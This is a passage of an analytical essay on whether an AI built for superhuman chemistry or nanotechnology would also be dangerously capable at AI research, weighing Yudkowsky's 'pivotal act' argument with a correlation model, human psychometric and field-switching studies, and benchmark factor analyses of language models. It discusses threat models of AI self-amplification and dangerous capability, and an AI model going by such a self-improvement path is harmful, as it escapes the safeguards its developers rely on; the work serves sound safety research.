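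Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't solve this. This is mainly an objection to the self-amplification of *G*. An AI chemist might still be good at AI research even if its research never led to an intelligence explosion.

The argument about nanotechnology goes from *H* to *G*, the reverse of Chalmers's, and his reasons for optimism about the correlation don't apply in that direction. One ability can track another without the reverse being true. Every surgeon knows some biology, but most biologists can't operate. Likewise, every superb AI designer might be a capable chemist even if some capable chemists aren't superb AI designers. Chalmers needs the abilities to go together in only one type of system, while Yudkowsky needs them to go together in every type that developers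 are likely to build in time, since a single exception could be the lopsided machine. Yudkowsky also can't rely on a chemistry AI that is unable to do AI research but creates another AI that does it, because creating that AI would itself be AI research.

Chalmers says little about AI with deliberately limited capacities. He thinks it might be a useful first step, but an unstable one, because somebody will eventually build AI without the limits. A pivotal act is supposed to solve this problem.

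### A model with two abilities

A simple statistical model shows how much the strength of the correlation matters. In the model, each AI system has a score for science and a score for AI research, both scaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The correlation between the scores is *r*, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, systems that score *s* in science score *r* × *s* in AI research on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) around that average.

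Suppose, for illustration, that a pivotal act requires a science score of 4 and that an AI becomes dangerous at an AI-research score of 3. If *r* is 0.5, an AI with a science score of 4 has an expected AI-research score of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The danger threshold is 1 point, or 1.15 standard deviations, above the expected score, so if scores are normally distributed, the AI has about a 12 per cent chance of reaching it. The table gives the results for other correlations and for a pivotal act that requires a science score of 6.

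| Correlation *r* | Expected AI-research score at *s* = 4 | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 3 at *s* = 4 | Chance of exceeding 3 at *s* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.31 | 99% | over 99% |

Even at a correlation of 0.95, the expected AI-research score is a little below the science score. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) describes how extreme cases on one measure are seldom as extreme on another. Height helps in basketball, but thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player don't play professionally. So an AI singled out for record-breaking chemistry will probably be less exceptional at AI research, though it may still be exceptional enough to be dangerous.

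The last column supports Yudkowsky's view, since at a correlation of 0.5, raising the science requirement from 4 to 6 increases the risk from 12 to 50 per cent. A moderate correlation therefore keeps the risk low only if the science requirement is not too high. MIRI makes a similar point about training an AI on medicine alone. Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act takes engineering noticeably beyond human ability, so he would presumably choose a high value of *s*.

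With the original numbers, Yudkowsky needs a correlation of about 0.94 to be 99 per cent sure that an AI capable of the pivotal act is also dangerous. Anyone who trusts an AI chemist to be harmless only because expertise is field-specific needs a correlation below about 0.18 to get the risk under 1 per cent. Ngo's position is consistent with almost any correlation in between, where the risk depends as much on the two thresholds as on the correlation.

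At a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent of the AIs good enough at science would be dangerous, which is far too high a risk to accept without testing, but the other 88 per cent would be below the threshold. A developer who could safely measure ability in AI research could build a few and keep a harmless one. The test would have to measure what an AI could quickly learn as well as what it could already do. At a correlation of 0.95, only about one in 190 would be harmless. Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists therefore depends on a high correlation, but a much lower one is enough to justify warning people against untested specialists.

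### What the correlation leaves out

Researchers have estimated correlations between abilities in people and in AI models, but these correlations can change. For AI, they depend on which systems people have built. Among general models of different sizes, the larger ones may be better at everything, which would make the correlation high. Adding a few hundred programs that only predict protein structures would lower it, even though none of the original models had changed.

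A correlation between models' scores in two subjects doesn't measure transfer. If richer companies buy more computing power and use it to train their models on both chemistry and programming, scores in both will rise together even if learning chemistry doesn't make a model better at programming.

A deliberate specialist is the hardest case for the model. Drexler's aircraft designer would come from a different population, in which developers had chosen the training to keep other abilities low. A correlation of 0.95 among ordinary AI systems would be very little help in predicting its abilities, just as the correlation between the lengths of people's left and right legs is little help in predicting the leg lengths of someone who has had an amputation. Yudkowsky's default claim depends on how much extra work it takes to build such a specialist, which *r* doesn't measure.

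Thresholds are a problem for the formula even among ordinary models, because it assumes that expected ability in AI research rises linearly with ability in science. If AI research requires one last skill, expected ability might stay flat across a wide range of science scores and then rise sharply. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* notes that financial sectors are largely uncorrelated in ordinary times but fall together in a crash. AI abilities might likewise be nearly independent in weak systems and closely linked in the strongest ones, or the reverse. In a normal distribution, only about one system in 32,000 has a science score of 4 or more, so developers would have few examples to check against before building such a system.

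## What human scientists show

People do both chemistry and AI research, so studying them is one way to estimate how closely ability in the two is related. Most of the evidence is indirect. Psychologists have measured how well a person's ability in one subject predicts ability in others, and researchers who study science itself have followed scientists who changed fields.

The chess and memory experiments don't settle whether competence in science and engineering carries over to AI research, because they measured what people gain from practice. Clever people could be good at every science even if practice at one hard task barely improves their performance at another.

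### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in different subjects. Their ranks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, those in French and mathematics at 0.67, and those in mathematics and music at 0.51. Every pair of subjects correlated positively. To explain this, Spearman proposed that each result depends on a general factor common to all the subjects, plus a factor specific to that subject. If two subjects have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the general factor. For example, subjects that correlate with the general factor at 0.9 and 0.7 should correlate with each other at 0.63.

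The factor predicts school results very well. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) compared the reasoning scores of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national exam results at 16. The general factor in the reasoning tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in the exams. The reasoning factor helped predict results in all 25 subjects, accounting for about 59 per cent of the variation in mathematics and 18 per cent in art and design.

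General ability predicts performance at work less well, and psychologists disagree about how much less. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier estimates had corrected too much for the fact that employers only see the job performance of people they hire, and estimated the correlation at 0.31. By that estimate, general ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in performance, so knowledge, effort and interest could also matter a lot.

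The correlations between subjects don't require a single ability behind them all. In 1916 another English psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that many small, unrelated abilities would produce much the same pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 of these abilities, each test draws on 500 at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5.

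Whether Spearman or Thomson was right hardly matters to a school that wants to predict exam results, but it matters a good deal for AI. If Spearman was right, a machine that is good at chemistry because it has a lot of the general factor could use all of it in AI research. If Thomson was right, a machine with only the 500 abilities that chemistry needs would have about half of those that AI research needs. Depending on which half it had, it might do AI research slowly or not at all.

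### Children who score high early

Getting good marks in school is very different from inventing something. The best evidence on inventors comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which psychologists began in 1971 and planned to run for 50 years. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study covers more than 5,000 talented people in five groups, including one of graduate students in science and engineering. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow of Vanderbilt University direct it.

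Ordinary school tests can't tell very clever children apart, because they all score near the maximum. The study therefore used the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with children under 13, whose scores on it spread about as widely as those of ordinary college applicants. The top 1 per cent differ from one another more than people tend to assume, with IQs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range.

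Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed up 2,409 of these children at least 25 years after the test, searching databases for their patents and books. Between them they had 817 patents and 93 books. Park added each child's mathematics and verbal scores to get a level, and subtracted the verbal score from the mathematics score to get a tilt. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. These were the average scores at about age 12 of people who went on to different achievements:

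| Later achievement | Mathematics | Verbal | Level (sum) | Tilt (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in science or engineering | 642 | 499 | 1,141 | +143 |
| PhD in the humanities | 553 | 572 | 1,125 | −19 |
| Patent | 626 | 471 | 1,097 | +155 |
| Novel or other literary work | 561 | 567 | 1,128 | −6 |
| Tenure-track science post at a top-50 US university | 697 | 534 | 1,231 | +163 |
| Tenure-track humanities post at a top-50 US university | 591 | 557 | 1,148 | +34 |

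Novelists and patent holders had similar levels, but their tilts differed by 1.67 standard deviations. The science and humanities groups never differed significantly in level. People with doctorates, university posts, patents or books had levels 0.68 to 1.09 standard deviations higher than the rest of the sample. So level helped to predict whether these children would achieve something unusual, and tilt helped to predict what it would be. The review *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* notes that level correlates strongly with the general factor of intelligence and that tilt is unrelated to it.

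*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared 1,586 of the children by the highest level of degree they later earned. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, people with higher mathematics scores before age 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific paper. Degree level alone therefore does not explain the link between early ability and later patents. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

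These results support the idea of a broad ability to learn science. A 12-year-old hasn't studied polymer chemistry or learned to train a neural network, so the score can't be measuring knowledge of either, yet it helps predict who will have a patent decades later.

The data don't show that people with patents in one field could have earned them in another, because each person appears with only one career. Park's category of science and engineering degrees also groups physical scientists, mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists together and leaves out biologists, so it can't show why one child becomes a chemist and another a programmer. Tilt doesn't help show that the two abilities are separate, since both fields favour mathematics. Park didn't have a test of spatial ability, but he expected that one would improve the predictions. It might also distinguish people who design molecules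 from people who design algorithms.

Much besides ability also matters. Newswise's *SAT Accurate Predictor of Future Creativity and Success for Bright Kids*, a press release, compares people who had one very high score at age 12 with the study's graduate students. Among men, 17.8 per cent of the high scorers and 32.1 per cent of the graduate students held a patent. Among women, the figures were 4.3 and 20.9 per cent. A person who has already chosen science and trained in it is more likely to earn a patent than a brilliant child who might enter any field.

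### Scientists who change field

If scientists in general could do any science equally well, changing fields would do little harm to their work. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues checked this on millions of papers and patents. They measured how far each new paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals that the two cited. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1. They calculated the overlap as the cosine of the angle between the two lists of citations, treated as vectors, and subtracted it from 1 to get the distance. If an author has always cited journals A and B equally and now writes a paper that cites B and C equally, the overlap is 0.5, so the distance is also 0.5.

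Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This was true in nearly every field and at every career stage, and the effect was stronger in recent decades than in earlier ones. It also held during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers from all over science suddenly began to write about the disease. Papers on the virus drew many citations on average, but those whose authors had moved further from their earlier work did worse.

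Some of this penalty has little to do with ability. Established scientists who change fields lose much of their reputation and network of colleagues, as well as their expertise. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, therefore studied people who had hardly any reputation to lose. They used 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023, 38.5 per cent of them from people whose last degree was in a different field.

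They measured the distance between two fields by how differently papers in each use the 20,000 most common words. The distance from computer hardware to the theory of computing was 0.07, from physics to astronomy 0.32, and from psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average change of field was 0.305, about the same as moving from physics to astronomy.

Applicants who made the average change of field were 5.3 per cent less likely to get a place than similar applicants who did not change, a difference of less than one percentage point when about 15 per cent of applicants succeed. Once enrolled, they were 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time, though the data fit anything from about 1 to 19 per cent. By the same formula, a move as large as that from psychology to neuroscience would make them about 21 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time. But Xiang and colleagues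 found no significant difference in how much the movers published or how often other researchers cited them, and no sign that they were more likely to have big successes.

A delay in graduating fits the idea that learning ability carries over but competence doesn't. The newcomers lack some knowledge, take time to acquire it, and then do about as well as everyone else. But this may overstate how well people adapt to a new field. The admissions committee had already turned away most applicants, and if it picked the movers most likely to cope, an average mover would do worse. On the other hand, people who change field might be more restless, and some of them would then have been slow to finish in any field.

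Both measures of distance also fail to capture the thinking a field requires, because they compare vocabulary and citations. A chemist minimising the energy of a molecule and an AI researcher minimising the error of a neural network use closely related mathematics, but either measure would put them far apart because they use different terms and cite different journals.

The penalty for changing fields is much smaller than the drop in ability that would make a brilliant nanotechnologist safely incapable of AI research. A vaccine paper by a physicist who has just entered the field may get fewer citations than a virologist's, but the physicist has still written a paper on vaccines that a journal was willing to publish.

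### Outsiders who win contests

Outsiders sometimes solve problems that a company's own scientists could not. InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly, posted scientific problems from companies' laboratories and offered a cash prize for each. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases for years. Up to 80,000 people received the problems. On average, about 240 people read the full details of a problem and ten sent in a solution. The companies judged 49 of the problems solved.

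In a survey, Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions to rate the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 who gave complete answers, 39 of them winners, each step away from a person's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, or about a fifth from one end of the scale to the other. They also retell another author's account of a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what everyone had taken for a problem in chemical engineering.

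The effect is small and rests on few winners, who rated for themselves how far the problem was from their own field. When Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded people who had worked in teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample. It also isn't clear that the winners were generalists. When the analysis controlled for distance and sex, people who listed fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win. Nearly three-quarters of winners had based their answer at least partly on an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. The typical successful outsider may have been a specialist with the right tool from another field rather than someone who is good at everything.

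The pivot penalty and the contest results can both be true, because Hill and colleagues averaged over everyone who moved, while a contest rewards the best of many attempts. Suppose that a company's chemists have failed, and that other chemists would mostly try the same methods and fail too. An outsider with a different method might have only a 3 per cent chance of success. If ten such outsiders try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. The company can therefore get a good result from a contest even though nearly all the outsiders fail, but it would usually be disappointed if it hired one of them at random.

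InnoCentive's staff also did much of the newcomer's work before each contest began. They helped the company turn its problem into two or three pages that scientists from many fields could follow, with a clear test of success, so solvers didn't have to know which questions in the field were worth asking. People could also skip a contest if they thought they had nothing to offer, and *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing* points out that distance from a problem can put people off entering. The outsiders who entered were probably those who had spotted a connection to the problem.

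A chemistry AI might help with AI research in the same way. If somebody gave it a well-defined problem, such as how to keep a signal steady through a hundred layers of a network, it might recognise something it knew from physics. An AI that ran its own research would have to find the problem first. But it could try a thousand ideas where InnoCentive had ten, so a low success rate per attempt would hold it back much less.

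### Moving into machine learning

Scientists who have moved from other fields into AI research are the closest human parallel to the AI that Yudkowsky has in mind. Neither study of field changes shows how well these scientists did, because Xiang and colleagues averaged over moves into 119 fields and Hill and colleagues averaged over all of science. The cases below are anecdotes about successful people.

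In 1982, John Hopfield, a physicist who had turned to biology, described a network that stores memories as states of low energy, much as a magnet settles into a stable arrangement. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish trained as theoretical physicists before leading OpenAI's 2020 work on how a model's error falls as developers add computing power. DeepMind later corrected that work's advice on model size. John Jumper simulated proteins and earned a doctorate in chemistry before leading the DeepMind team that built AlphaFold 2.

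A one-year residency that Google began in 2016 gives some evidence of how long retraining takes. It took in people from physics, biology and other fields as well as computer science, and some were publishing machine learning research by the end of the year, much less time than a PhD takes. But Google chose a few residents from many applicants, and gave them expert supervisors and a great deal of computing power.

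Like the contest winners, the physicists brought a way of thinking with them. Hopfield used the physics of magnets, and Kaplan and McCandlish looked for simple laws relating a few large quantities, as physicists do. Jumper stayed close to his first subject, since building AlphaFold 2 required knowledge of proteins. So it is hard to say how much of their success came from cleverness and how much from relevant knowledge.

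The stories also leave out everyone who tried and gave up. If a thousand physicists took up machine learning and ten became famous, those ten would look just as impressive whatever happened to the rest. A useful count would include everyone who made the attempt and record what they had done before, how long they took to produce original work and how many returned to their old field. The cases do show that the move is possible, sometimes within a few years and sometimes to the front of the field. Anyone who thinks expertise in physics or chemistry is useless in AI research has to explain these cases.

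### From people to machines

The main obstacle for people entering a new field is the time it takes to learn it. Xiang and colleagues cite research showing that scientists tend to avoid large changes of topic even when substantial grant money is available for making them. Learning time would be a much smaller obstacle for an AI that learned much faster. The AI also wouldn't need a reputation, since a better training method works whether or not anybody cites its inventor. So the human pivot penalty probably overstates how hard changing fields would be for a machine that can learn as people do and can get the material.

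That is a large condition, because human chemists have many skills besides chemistry. They learned to talk, read and do algebra before choosing a subject, and most can write at least a little code. Spearman's correlations come from children with much the same kind of brain, in the same classrooms. They describe how people who share that background differ from one another, so we can't use them to predict what a system would be like without it, trained only on molecules. The human evidence therefore seems a fair guide to a chemistry AI built on a general model, but a poor guide to one trained from scratch on chemical data.

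Selection effects make the data on human scientists hard to interpret, even as evidence about people. Universities choose scientists partly for general ability, so scientists vary less in general ability than the public does, and more of the variation in their success comes from what they know. This makes expertise look more specific among scientists than it would in a random sample. But scientists who change fields have usually chosen one where they expect to do well, which makes ability look more general. There is no reason to think these two effects cancel out.

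Human data also don't cover the level of ability that a pivotal act is supposed to need. Lubinski and Benbow found that differences in ability continue to matter throughout the top 1 per cent, so nothing suggests that extra ability stops mattering just below genius. But a system that could invent what no person can would be more able than everyone in their sample.

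## What AI models show

Researchers can study AI models in ways they can't study scientists. They can give hundreds of models the same tests and see whether those that do best in science also do best at AI research. They can also train the same model twice, changing only the subjects it learns, and see how its other abilities change. People cite both kinds of result as evidence that AI is "general", but only the training experiments measure transfer.

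### One number for many tests

Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a way to score the answers. Researchers use factor analysis to find out how much the benchmarks have in common. Psychologists use the same method to find a general factor in people's test scores. To see how it works and how it can mislead, suppose that eight models take one test in chemistry and another in AI research.

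| Model | Chemistry | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Small 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Small 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Small 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Large 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Large 2 | 70 | 80 |
| Large 3 | 80 | 70 |
| Large 4 | 80 | 80 |

Across all eight models, the two scores correlate at 0.96, but the correlation comes entirely from the gap between small models and large ones. Within each group there is no correlation. A small model that scores 30 in chemistry, for example, is as likely to score 20 in AI research as 30. The same gap produces the general factor found by factor analysis and principal component analysis, two closely related methods that replace a model's scores with a single number that preserves as much of the variation between models as possible. With two tests, the number is in effect the sum of the scores, and it accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, where *r* is the correlation.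 Here that is 98 per cent, a stronger general factor than any psychologist has found in people.

The same arithmetic works for more tests. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance. For five tests that correlate at 0.875, that is 90 per cent.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences in language models' test scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three across 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one across 591 models, which accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The disagreement matters less than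 it seems for the argument about AI research, because none of the three factors corresponds to a particular subject, and chemistry and AI research would presumably both draw on reasoning.

More recent analyses also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists usually report for people.

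Krakauer also looked for changes over time. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. The drop might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer accepts that the later group, with four models, is too small to establish a second factor.

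### What the Epoch index leaves over

The best-known current version of the single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts the model's score as 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), where *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The predicted score is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty, and 88 per cent when *α*(*C* − *D*) is 2. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

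A single number per model predicts real scores well only because models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on the others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a coding benchmark predicts how models will rank in mathematics nearly as well as a second mathematics benchmark does.

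The two-ability model described earlier uses invented thresholds. In that model, an AI good enough for a pivotal act would have about a 35 per cent chance of being dangerously good at AI research if the correlation were 0.68, and about a 60 per cent chance if it were 0.79. These figures are not estimates of a real risk, because Epoch's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and do not include AI research. But with a correlation of this size, a developer could not safely assume that the AI was dangerous or that it was harmless.

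Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remains in benchmark scores after the general component is removed. In its data, that component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark in the published list contributed to it with a positive weight. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, had a weight of 0.30. WeirdML, in which a model has to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, is the closest thing on the list to AI research, and its weight was almost as high, at 0.26.

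The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to video understanding and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the post's author said the pattern was simply Claude. The five models that scored highest were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software with little supervision, and this had not also made them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

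The post contrasts two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that have every ability and developers fund work on all of them. Epoch took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence does seem slight. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and Claude has since overcome its weakness at mathematics, as its part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. That change could have come from general improvement or from Anthropic's work on mathematics, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*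 (2026) still listed the cause of the correlation as an open question.

### Size, money and missing specialists

Model size produced the whole general factor in the invented example, and it is also a problem in real data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) concludes that the usual factor models wrongly treat an AI model's scale as a capability. It criticizes observational scaling laws for the same reason. Ruan and colleagues introduced that method in 2024 to predict how AI models will do on complex tasks from a few components of their scores on simpler ones. A statistical model that treated scale differently gave a more parsimonious fit to the scores than the factor models, and it predicted new scores better than the scaling laws.

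Release dates have a similar effect. For one benchmark, Epoch includes models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two tests would rank those two models the same way, even if the tests measured unrelated skills. Correlations between benchmarks can be lower when they cover only recent models. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a simple coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

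Krakauer points to another difference from human testing. Nearly all large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so two abilities may go together because models learn both from the same web pages. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to improve on them, which could also make scores on different tests correlate.

How damaging this is depends on which claim the correlation is meant to support. Yudkowsky's claim is about what developers will get unless they do special work, and at present they get a general model whose scores rise more or less together. The cause of the correlation hardly matters to that claim. But a developer who wants to build an AI chemist without also building an AI researcher needs to know what would happen if the company stopped paying for training in one of the two fields, and the correlation doesn't show that.

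Specialised systems, which might have shown that competence in one field need not carry over to others, are mostly missing from the data. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to include a model in its general index, and warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A program that predicts protein structures can't answer history questions or repair software, so it is left out. The general factor therefore describes models that developers intended to be general.

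Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show when a model is stronger in some fields than in others. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether models have improved equally fast in mathematics and software engineering.

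### AI research and general ability

Direct comparisons with AI research are scarce. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do research with sparse autoencoders, which separate the activity inside a neural network into features that people can interpret. It compares four leading models' results with their scores on the Intelligence Index, a general measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The rank correlation was 0.8, with only the bottom two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a different order on the two lists.

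Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high one time in six. The correlation was only 0.4 on two of the benchmark's three parts. The comparison avoids one weakness of the larger studies, because all four models were of roughly the same generation, with general scores between 47 and 52. But it compares AI research with general ability rather than with chemistry. Interpretability research is also a borderline case of what the argument means by AI research, because it aims to understand models.

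### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them with people rather than with one another. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To find it, researchers plot the model's success rate against task length, fit a falling S-shaped curve, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR first did this for software and AI research tasks, where the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and perhaps every four months in 2024.

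METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks. Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own tasks formed a cluster, with horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months each, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved most slowly, with its horizon doubling in about 20 months.

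(The lengths are long out of date, since METR was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, but the comparison between fields is what matters here.)

One would expect this cluster if a single ability served both science questions and AI research, but also if the same companies were buying training data for both. The slower progress of self-driving is suggestive, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Tesla's software is a specialised system that would not automatically benefit from whatever improved language models, and METR had to measure it by a different method.

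The science part of the comparison is also the weakest. METR took it from GPQA Diamond, where longer questions were clearly harder for an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, but not much harder for the better Gemini 2.5 Pro. A time horizon has little meaning when length doesn't predict difficulty. Answering a multiple-choice chemistry question is also a different task from inventing a material, however long the question takes a person. METR expected benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field because they are cheap to run and score, which lets developers train on similar tasks. Its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

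### Training on mathematics alone

Experiments that change a model's training can separate transfer from shared investment. In Huan, Li and colleagues' *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), the researchers took one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it further on nothing but mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitation. A larger model wrote out its reasoning on each problem, the researchers kept the solutions with correct answers, and the copy learned to reproduce them word by word. Another learned by reinforcement. It wrote its own solutions, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. These were their scores, in per cent:

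| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

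Both methods taught the model a lot of mathematics and improved its answers to science questions. But the copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the copy trained by reinforcement improved on everything in the table. Huan and colleagues saw much the same in more than 20 models trained by others. In those trained by reinforcement, more of the improvement consistently carried over to other fields.

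Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how much each method changes the model. They compared the probabilities a model gives to possible next words before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed these probabilities far less than imitation did, and on mathematics problems it mainly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "but" and "so". Imitation affected many words unrelated to the task. This makes sense, because a model that learns from its own attempts only has to change what was going wrong, while a model that copies a teacher also has to adopt the teacher's way of writing.

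The gain of 10.9 points in programming is probably the most relevant result for AI research, since much of AI research is programming and the copy practised none during the experiment. This is real transfer, and much more than brain-training studies find in people. But the copy had learned all its Python before the experiment, and if the changed words are a good guide, the experiment mostly taught it to keep going and check its work.

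The large gain in planning deserves less weight. Huan and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate short solutions, without the long reasoning. Its score in competition mathematics rose only from 13 to 16, but its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a larger gain than either copy in the table made. Better mathematical reasoning can hardly explain that. A more likely explanation is that the original model, which had not been trained to answer questions, often failed to give its answer in the form the test required, and that any training of this kind would have fixed the problem.

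### Training across six fields

Mathematics might be an unusually good subject to learn from, so it helps to try others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do without running it, and answering questions about tables. For each field, they trained a model on 3,000 problems from that field alone and then tested it on all six. Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) showed very similar patterns.

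The model improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when it was trained on other fields. It improved much less in the remaining three fields unless it was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the original model's training data already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science from the web, so further training in almost any field helped it use that material. In their account, the data included far fewer logic grids, so the model had to learn something new to solve them.

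If they are right, these experiments are stronger evidence about a chemistry AI built on a general model than about one trained only on molecules. A general model has already been trained on text about machine learning, so training it heavily on chemistry might bring out an ability in AI research that it partly had, while a model trained from scratch on molecules would have no such ability to bring out.

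Evidence from repeated attempts fits this explanation. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, so researchers can look for hidden ability by giving a model many tries. On competition mathematics, the trained 7-billion-parameter model did better than its untrained version when each had a few tries, but the untrained version had caught up by 64 tries. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but had enabled it to solve few new ones. On a logic puzzle that the model had probably seldom seen before, the trained version stayed ahead as the number of tries increased.

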